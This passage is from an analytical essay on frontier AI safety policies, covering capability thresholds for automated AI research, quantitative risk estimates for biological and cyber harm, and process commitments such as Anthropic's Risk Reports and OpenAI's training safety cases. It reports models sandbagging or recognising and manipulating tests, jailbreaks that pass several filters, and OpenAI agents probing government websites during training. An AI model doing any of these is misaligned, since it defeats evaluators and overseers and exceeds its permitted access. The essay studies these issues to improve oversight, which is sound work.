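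In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its capability tests in advance. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, it required an argument that a model was far enough from the capability threshold. This let the company use its best current evidence, but it left no score that would count as a failure.

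A more recent difficulty is that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" when the difference is large enough to undermine the test's validity. Under its April 2025 plan, OpenAI could either find a way to draw out the model's real abilities or assume a cautious upper bound on them. In the worked example, a developer that suspected sandbagging might treat a score of 60% as 80% and reduce the acceptable failure rate to 0.02%.

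A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested matters most for tests of the model's own intentions. A run of 1,500 clean trials could come from a model that would never sabotage its developer's work, or from one that recognised all 1,500 tests, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't help to tell these apart. Anthropic says that it can't guarantee meeting its standard for misaligned models partly because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Recognition does less damage to a test of a separate filter, because the filter screens messages whatever the model behind it is trying to do.

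Finally, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer separate them. If the virology test in the example were saturated, the developer would know that its models had passed the 60% limit, but not whether one was ten times more dangerous than another. ai.rud.is reported that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research were saturated by August 2026. Anthropic had already said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

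### Two limits on the pace of AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to write measurable limits for automated AI research, which makes it a useful test of whether companies can do this. They fear that AI systems that speed up AI research could produce dangerous abilities faster than people can prepare for them.

OpenAI's April 2025 plan gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level. The first is a sustained fivefold speed-up over 2024 in producing new generations of models, for example to one every four weeks. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If the company waited three months to confirm a four-week pace, it would have produced about three new generations before it knew that it should have stopped. The second is a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which could give an earlier warning. But OpenAI attaches no score to "superhuman", so this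 threshold is easier to dispute than the first.

Anthropic chose a factor of two but has changed what must double. Between February and July 2026 it published three definitions, one each in versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December.

| Version | What would meet the threshold | Baseline for the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
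| 3.1, April | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due to automation, that could lead to more acceleration | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July | The same, but more acceleration must seem likely | That expected rate, and also the fastest extended rate Anthropic has seen without such help |

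Anthropic made the April change after readers pointed out that the February wording was ambiguous. It could have meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic chose the rate of progress and defined it with an example. If computing power and algorithms each normally contribute a threefold gain in a year, together they give a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years of that progress in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

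The July change dealt with a harder case. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI progress was once ninefold a year and would by now have slowed to threefold without help from AI. If AI keeps it at ninefold, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, because a ninefold gain would take two years at the threefold rate. The April definition could count this as crossing the threshold. The July definition does not, because progress is no faster than it was before. Anthropic argued that a steady trend could well stay steady, whereas the threshold was meant to detect self-reinforcing AI progress. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

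There are sensible reasons for both revisions, but the July one also made the threshold harder to reach just as Anthropic's models were getting close to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July, a week after the change, had plausibly crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved at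 both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small for anyone to measure reliably. In a broader study of Anthropic's progress up to October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic would therefore fail if it had to be confident that the factor was below two, but pass if critics had to be confident that it was above two. The policy's test is whether the company will "observe or expect" a doubling, and it doesn't specify how confident the company has to be.

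More data might not have settled the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, reached a firmer view from the public version, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

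On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for its newest model, dated the day before, said that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the filing concerned where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

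By using the word "expect", Anthropic avoids the delay built into OpenAI's lagging indicator, but outsiders can't check the result. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative to avoid helping other developers.

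Anthropic could have rewritten the threshold a third time, but in November it declared the threshold met. Mowshowitz had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a lab would do something like rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. Anthropic's declaration is some evidence that even a badly defined limit can constrain the company that wrote it.

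Meeting the threshold doesn't mean that Anthropic had exceeded a tolerable level of risk. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and described the threshold as an early warning. A threshold with a safety margin should be met before the danger is high. But Anthropic hasn't shown how much risk a doubled pace would bring, nor has OpenAI for a fivefold one. Without that last step of Campos and colleagues' method, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's threshold is too cautious or OpenAI's would be met too late.

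## Whether catastrophic AI risk can be estimated well enough

Experts can estimate catastrophic AI risk only roughly, and their figures often differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. Estimates this rough can show that some models need safeguards, but usually not that a model with safeguards meets a strict limit, such as the 1 in 10,000 a year in the worked example.

The main objection to numerical criteria is that there are no past cases to count. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the likelihood of catastrophic risks as uncertain and notes that the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments. A figure such as 1 in 20,000 is therefore an opinion, but it looks like a measurement, and a board that hears it may not ask the questions it would have asked if told "we think the risk is low".

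### What testing can't establish

Engineers who write flight software have argued for decades about whether catastrophic risk can be estimated well enough, because regulators want catastrophic failures to be extremely rare. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testing would take to show that a system was reliable enough.

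Suppose the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. A system that just meets this target runs for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, between failures. If engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure. To distinguish this system reliably from one ten times worse, they would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years.

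Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs early in testing to less than 0.1% after a few more fixes. From that trend, they projected that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record proves. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who knows nothing else about the system. If it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, then:

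chance of surviving a further time *t* = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about one chance in a million of running another billion. An observer who already trusted the system can be more confident, but the extra confidence comes from that earlier trust, not from the test.

Good working methods don't supply the missing evidence either. On similar assumptions, if a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it does so again is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini criticised the certification of airliner software on these grounds. As they described it, the rules required a very low probability of failure, acknowledged that nobody could demonstrate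 it, and relied on guidelines for good practice instead.

Another shortcut is to combine several imperfect safeguards and multiply their failure rates, which works only if they fail independently. If they do, two filters that each miss 1% of attacks should together miss only 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. AI filters could have the same problem, since a jailbreak that disguises a request well enough to get past one filter may also get past another.

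Despite these results, a developer can measure how often its safeguards fail. The worked example required about 1,500 clean trials, which is expensive but possible, because the testers supply the attacks and don't have to wait for them. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of catastrophe itself. By the same rule, 95% confidence that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and there is only one world to observe. The developer therefore has to rely on experts' estimates of that chance.

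Some safety engineers would rather not put numbers on design faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reported that colleagues they respected considered such figures a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, arguing that one benefit of using probabilities is that a calculation can reveal that there is little reason to be confident in a system.

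### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Cybercrime is one of the easier risks to estimate because attacks happen all the time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models for SaferAI of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. Each model multiplies four factors to estimate the damage per year:

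number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers who used little or no AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could complete particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. This method converts a benchmark score into an estimate of harm, which most safety plans do not do.

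Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They answered twice, with a discussion in between. Recruiting people for every scenario would have taken too long, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. They then ran simulations using each expert's range of answers, which produced a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

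In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage. An AI that could complete all the benchmark tasks raised it further. In the other two scenarios, current AI seemed to reduce the damage, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which left out some of the extreme losses that had raised the earlier average. A change in how the experts expressed their uncertainty could therefore look like a change in risk.

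The human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, differed much more, with the simulated experts' figures up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'. Multiplying factors makes this kind of gap likely. If each of the four factors is three times too low, the total is 81 times too low.

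The human answers weren't entirely reliable either. One expert estimating the effect of AI gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard. Murray and colleagues also left out how defenders would respond, and had to work with poor data because criminals publish little about their failures and victims often hide attacks.

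They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, so these models can't be used for a pass-fail limit today, even though there is far more data on cybercrime than on biological attacks or loss of control.

### Forecasts of biological risk

There is much less evidence for estimating the risk from biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) judged the existing research on whether AI increases that risk to be new, often speculative, or limited in its methods. Despite these weaknesses, forecasters have since made numerical estimates of the risk.

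In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

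The experts also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% with two sets of protections. AI companies would keep their models' weights private and guard against jailbreaks. Governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers, so an AI developer controls only part of the reduction.

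Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the conditional forecast was right, the risk should have been about 1.5% from then on. But when the institute asked a new panel a similar question after August 2025, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The panels and the wording differed, which limits the comparison, but the result suggests that experts' conditional estimates are a weak basis for setting a capability threshold.

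*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the reasoning behind such numbers more explicit. It models epidemics that one person or a very small group causes deliberately, using six inputs: how many people have a given education, what share of them could make a virus, how often the authorities would stop them, how many would try, how likely an outbreak would be to spread, and how many people it would kill.

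Righetti estimated a yearly chance of 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI became good enough at coaching people through laboratory work and attack planning, and nobody added safeguards, the estimate rose to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

The medians were close, but the reviewers split sharply into two camps over one input, whether there is a known virus design that could start an epidemic. Righetti gave their survey answers little weight on this point and relied heavily on private conversations with experts. Righetti published few details of these because the subject is sensitive, which is sensible but leaves outsiders unable to check one of the most important assumptions.

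Broader surveys give much higher figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe over five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. If those areas were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by the early 2030s would be at least 85%. The areas overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but anyone using these figures would have to work out how much lower. The survey also counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is a much lower threshold than 100,000 deaths.

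Even the choice of average changes the estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%.

### A laboratory trial that surprised the forecasters

Some inputs to these estimates can be tested. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to try tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used as a laboratory tool. Active Site randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet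 plus AI models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all three tasks, against 6.6% of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 forecasters made before the results were known. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, about five times the actual rate. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters came closest, with 16%. The people who know the most about a field may therefore be the wrong people to estimate its risks, or at least to do so alone.

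The trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn many novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. The percentages amount to about four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a rough 95% range for AI's effect runs from reducing the success rate by 80% to almost tripling it.

The trial's result also may not hold for later models. Models have improved greatly since then, and one that gives better practical guidance, or a user more skilled at using it, could produce a different result. The trial did not test people with laboratory experience, for whom AI might remove the last obstacle. Because the organisers supplied the materials, it also did not measure how hard they are to obtain.

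By contrast, Scale AI, an AI data company, found that novices generally did better on written biosecurity tasks with AI's help, and that the advantage often grew as they spent longer on a task. Nearly 90% reported no real difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If help on written tasks doesn't carry over to the laboratory, a capability threshold that relies on written tests will overstate the danger. Forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on the virologists' test and overestimated how much it would help novices.

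After seeing the trial's results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Originally, a quarter of the estimates were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, so the middle half covered a 200-fold range. That range narrowed considerably after forecasters saw the results and one another's forecasts, though closer agreement doesn't show that they were right.

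| Source | Event | Yearly chance at baseline | With more capable AI | With protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza | 0.4% |
| Righetti | Epidemic from an attack by one person or a very small group | 0.15% | 1.0% | Not estimated here |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | Not estimated here |
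| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial | 0.7% if AI made novices five times as successful | Not estimated |

### How developers describe the risk

Developers rarely publish a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, describes the risks of misalignment in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated". Anthropic supports these phrases with an argument about what its models can do, what they are inclined to do and how well it can control them, not a calculation. It was more willing to use numbers for how much AI had sped up its research.

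This caution is reasonable because, although a company can observe its own pace of research, it has no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. But a term like "very unlikely" can cover a wide range of probabilities. Even the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which publishes a scale for such terms, uses it for anything up to 10%.

Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards would prevent the harm 80% of the time. The remaining risk is 5% × 20%, or 1 in 100. Another reader takes the same phrases to mean 0.1% and 99%, which leaves a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000, the model fails on the first reading, with a risk 100 times the limit, and passes on the second, with a risk one-tenth of the limit.

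Replacing a number with a vague phrase doesn't make a risk estimate more honest. A developer who writes "Our best guess is 1 in 10,000, but we can't rule out 1 in 100" acknowledges more uncertainty than one who writes "very unlikely", and gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

### What a rough estimate can settle

One reply to the objection is that even a poor estimate exposes the assumptions behind it. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing specific numbers will let experts find exactly where they disagree. This has already worked to some extent in biology. Righetti's model showed that the reviewers were divided about virus designs, and the laboratory trial gave forecasters a result to check their beliefs about novices against.

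The reply holds when someone publishes the whole risk model and the harm has identifiable steps, as attacks do. It is much weaker for misalignment, because nobody has a comparable list of steps by which an AI model would escape human control. An estimate may therefore be little more than one person's overall impression, and publishing it as a percentage would expose few assumptions.

Another reply is that some decisions don't require precision. Suppose a developer will tolerate an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.01%, and is considering releasing Righetti's hypothetical AI coach without safeguards. The central estimate is that this would add about 0.85 percentage points, 85 times the limit. A crude low estimate, made by subtracting the low end of one range from the low end of the other, is still 0.13 points, or 13 times the limit, so optimists and pessimists should agree that the model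 fails.

The estimates are much less useful once safeguards are in place. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, safeguards brought the estimated risk down to 0.4%, against a baseline of 0.3%. The difference of 0.1 percentage points is ten times the developer's limit but tiny compared with the disagreement among forecasters, so nobody could confidently say from these figures whether the safeguarded model passes or fails. Leading developers now face this decision because they can no longer rely on their models being incapable.

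A developer can partly work around the uncertainty about attackers by designing its safeguards, which are easier to measure, for the pessimistic end of the range. At that end, Righetti's coach adds almost 12 percentage points. To bring that down to 0.01%, the safeguards could let through no more than about 1 attempt in 1,200. A developer could test whether they meet that limit by checking that they block every attempt in roughly 3,500 trials. The result still depends on how accurate the range is and how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

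The strictest reply is that a developer fails if it can't put an upper bound on the risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already count some dangerous abilities against a model if they can't rule them out, but neither applies the same rule to the risk that remains after safeguards.

Littlewood and Strigini mention a milder version from the British nuclear industry. Its guidelines barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the software's makers believed. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety systems. An AI safety plan could similarly cap the reliability that a developer may claim for any one filter.

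The full version of the rule is most convincing when the possible harm is enormous and irreversible, and the developer already knows that its model can cause it. The developer chose to build the model, so it can reasonably be expected to supply the evidence. But with a limit as low as 1 in 10,000, the rule could block every highly capable model, since nobody can yet show that the risk of misalignment is that low. People who want that result should defend it as a ban on such models, because a test that no model can pass doesn't distinguish safer models from more dangerous ones.

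Littlewood and Strigini saw two honest choices when nobody can show that a system meets its safety requirement. The makers can keep the system out of use, or openly set a looser requirement and defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk. A developer that chose the second would have to tell the public how much more risk it wanted them to bear.

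## How process promises work and what they can guarantee

A developer that can't show its model's risk is below a limit can still promise to follow a set procedure for finding dangers and to let other people check its reasoning. Studies of other industries suggest that such promises can reduce harm, at least for a while. But the promises guarantee only that the company carries out the steps. A procedure reliably stops a dangerous model only if somebody applies a stated standard and has the power to reject the model. Neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's newest guidelines fully provide for that.

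### What Anthropic has to write

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models that the public can use on a given date. It also covers any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. The report has to include:

- the threat models that Anthropic considered, and how it chose them
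- tests and other evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the absolute risk that remains from each threat, and an overall assessment
- whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why
- noteworthy changes to safeguards since the last report, and any goals for improving them that the company missed

If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models pose that risk anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with its rivals', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

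These requirements are demanding, and a company that meets them will give critics plenty of information to examine, but no answer counts as a failure. Anthropic has to explain "whether" the benefits justify the risks, so a report that concluded they didn't would still contain everything the policy requires. Similarly, once a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep to that description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It could weaken a filter and still keep this promise by reporting the change, although it says it should make "a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

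Anthropic doesn't publish a report with every new model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. It has 30 days to publish one for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic decides what counts as significant in both cases.

### Who criticises Anthropic's reports, and who decides

Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and other staff look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report. As in version 2.2, they also decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy or develop as a result. They then share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors. The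 board and the trust have to approve the report only if the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

Outside review is required only if the trust requests it, or if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and leaves so much out of its public version that readers couldn't judge the conclusions for themselves. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has declared that threshold met, but not by its newest model, so it is unclear whether any current model counts as highly capable.

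Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and the trust has to approve them. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can publish anything except confidential information. METR, for example, publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models were below the research threshold.

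Outside reviewers have no power to stop anything. They receive the report within a week of its submission to Anthropic's board and trust. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside review before the board and trust see the report.

About once a year, Anthropic also has an outside auditor check whether it followed its main procedures. The audit covers compliance, "not substantive outcomes", so the auditor could rightly find that Anthropic had followed its reporting procedure even if Anthropic reported that a model was very dangerous and the chief executive released the model anyway.

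### What counts as a "strong argument"

The policy contains a standard for judging safety, but Anthropic addresses it to the whole industry. For each of four kinds of danger, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for a specific conclusion. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If AI systems have enough access and ability to sabotage their developer, the developer should argue that the systems won't do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely.

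Anthropic expects to meet the standard for both of these dangers but doesn't guarantee it. It says it can't commit to following all its recommendations if it's the only company doing so. It began separating its own plans from its advice to the industry in February 2026.

The conclusions are reasonably precise, and critics can challenge an argument for any of them, but the word "strong" is much less precise. Anthropic lists the kinds of evidence an argument will probably need, such as a case that users can't reliably get round the safeguards, but doesn't specify how confident the developer must be. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

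Verbal standards can work, as "beyond reasonable doubt" does in criminal courts without a percentage attached. But the prosecutor doesn't decide whether that standard has been met, and appeal courts have corrected bad applications of it for centuries. Anthropic proposes a similar separation, in which third parties would decide which arguments are adequate. Until third parties take on that role, each developer that adopts the standard judges its own argument.

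Safety cases raise the same difficulty. A safety case has to show that a system is "acceptably safe" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) or that it doesn't pose unacceptable risk (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). It can't itself settle what risk is acceptable, so a company can promise to argue that its system is acceptably safe without saying what "acceptably safe" means.

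### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies safety cases earlier, during training, when a model may be dangerous even though no one outside the company has used it. The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI had just paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites, the second such pause in three months.

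The most detailed account of the procedure comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It has six main steps:

1. Before starting or continuing a run, the training team writes a safety case.
2. A colleague writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
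4. During the run, staff have a fixed time to acknowledge each high-priority alert. If nobody does, the affected run pauses automatically.
5. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every run concerned.
6. After a serious incident of misalignment, the company investigates the cause, publishes its findings and tells affected third parties as soon as possible.

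The safety case has to cover three layers of protection: training, containment and monitoring. In training, OpenAI wants people and AI agents to find faulty tasks that a model could score well on by cheating, and it wants to track whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Containment means securing both the closed environments in which models work and the research computers that run them. Monitoring should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

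The guidelines also address damage that spreads from one model to the next. Developers use models to write training data and to grade other models, so a misaligned model could influence its successors. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI wants staff to be able to trace every such use and undo its effects.

OpenAI hasn't firmly promised any of this. It writes that safety documentation "should be required" before a frontier run continues, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI was reportedly putting the recommendations into practice and expected to revise them. If it continued a run without a dissenting report, a critic could accuse it of ignoring its own advice, but would struggle to show that it had broken a commitment. OpenAI says it is working on a framework that would codify the practices, and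 how binding they become will depend heavily on its wording.

The table compares the two procedures, treating OpenAI's guidelines as if they were commitments.

| | Anthropic's Risk Reports | OpenAI's training guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| What the company writes | An assessment of its models' risks every three to six months | A safety case before a run starts or continues |
| Who criticises it | Other staff, and sometimes outside reviewers | The author of a dissenting report, then senior leaders |
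| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
| What the company publishes | A redacted report, and outside reviews where they are compulsory | Findings from serious incidents |
| What would count as a breach | A late report, a missing part, or no review when one was compulsory | A run that continued without a case, after a veto, or after an urgent alert went unanswered |

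### Conditions that can be failed

Some of these steps contain pass-fail conditions. The clearest example is OpenAI's automatic pause, which stops a run if staff don't acknowledge an alert before the deadline. The pause doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe or rely on people under pressure to finish the run to decide to stop it.

But the condition measures only whether somebody responded, and responding is easier than finding out what went wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run produces a million agent sessions a day, ten of which involve serious misbehaviour. The monitor flags all ten, along with 0.1% of the harmless sessions, so staff receive about 1,010 alerts a day. If each took half an hour to investigate, the company would need more than 60 full-time investigators. Acknowledging an alert might take only a few seconds, so a tired team could meet every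 deadline and still miss all ten real cases. The rule would be much stronger if it also set a deadline for an explanation that a second person had checked.

The requirement to have a safety case is also pass-fail, but it covers only whether the document exists. The veto, by contrast, depends on a reviewer's judgement. A critic with access to the records could prove that OpenAI had continued a vetoed run, but couldn't show that a reviewer should have used the veto, because the guidelines set no level of risk at which a reviewer must use it. The plan to pause after a new discovery has a similar weakness, since it depends on someone judging whether the discovery could invalidate the safety case.

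Anthropic's conditions mostly lead to more procedure. A late report would break its promise, and a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model requires an outside review. Within the reporting procedure, though, no finding about risk automatically stops a release. (The policy has separate clauses about delaying development, which depend on what competitors do.)

### Why regulators sometimes choose procedures

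Requiring a procedure can be the best rule available. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the standard argument in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which distinguishes rules by the stage at which the regulator intervenes. The regulator can require particular equipment or methods, such as a specific filter for a factory. It can limit the result, such as how much pollution leaves the chimney. Or it can require the company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them, which the paper calls management-based regulation.

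Limits on results work well if the regulator can measure results easily, and equipment requirements work well if companies are similar enough to use the same equipment. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning requirements make sense when neither is true. A food regulator can't test every meal for bacteria, and precautions written for a cannery would be of little use in a bakery. Each company knows its own production line far better than the regulator does, so the regulator requires it to use that knowledge to write a plan.

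Much of this applies to AI. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of catastrophe, and developers know more about their models than governments do. The technology also changes so quickly that a fixed list of safeguards could soon be out of date, although the leading developers are fairly similar, which might seem to favour such a list. Anthropic says of its own policy that a specific list of controls for future models proved "overly rigid", and that it can't yet say in detail which tests and safeguards will be needed.

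The argument has two conditions that AI developers may not meet. One is that the company's interests overlap with the public's. A food company that poisons its customers will lose them, so it has a reason to plan well. An AI company also has a lot to lose from a disaster, but it can't lose more than it is worth, and the harm to everyone else could be many times larger.

The other condition is that someone outside the company checks its plans and whether it carries them out. Coglianese and Lazer warn that without this check, companies may follow the process without making a real effort. Under a voluntary safety plan, the company also writes the rule it is supposed to follow.

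### Whether procedures reduce harm

*Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), by Lori Bennear, is the best-known statistical study of management-based regulation. It examined laws in 14 American states that required factories to plan how to use or release less toxic material. Most of these laws left factories free to ignore their plans. Using data on about 31,000 factories, Bennear estimated that the laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30%, but the effect disappeared after about six years. One plausible explanation is that planning revealed cheap improvements that factories had overlooked, and once they had made these, there was less to gain from planning again.

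This is better evidence than a simple comparison between states, because Bennear followed the same factories over time. But the factories reported their own releases, and cutting the weight of chemicals released may not reduce harm to people by the same proportion.

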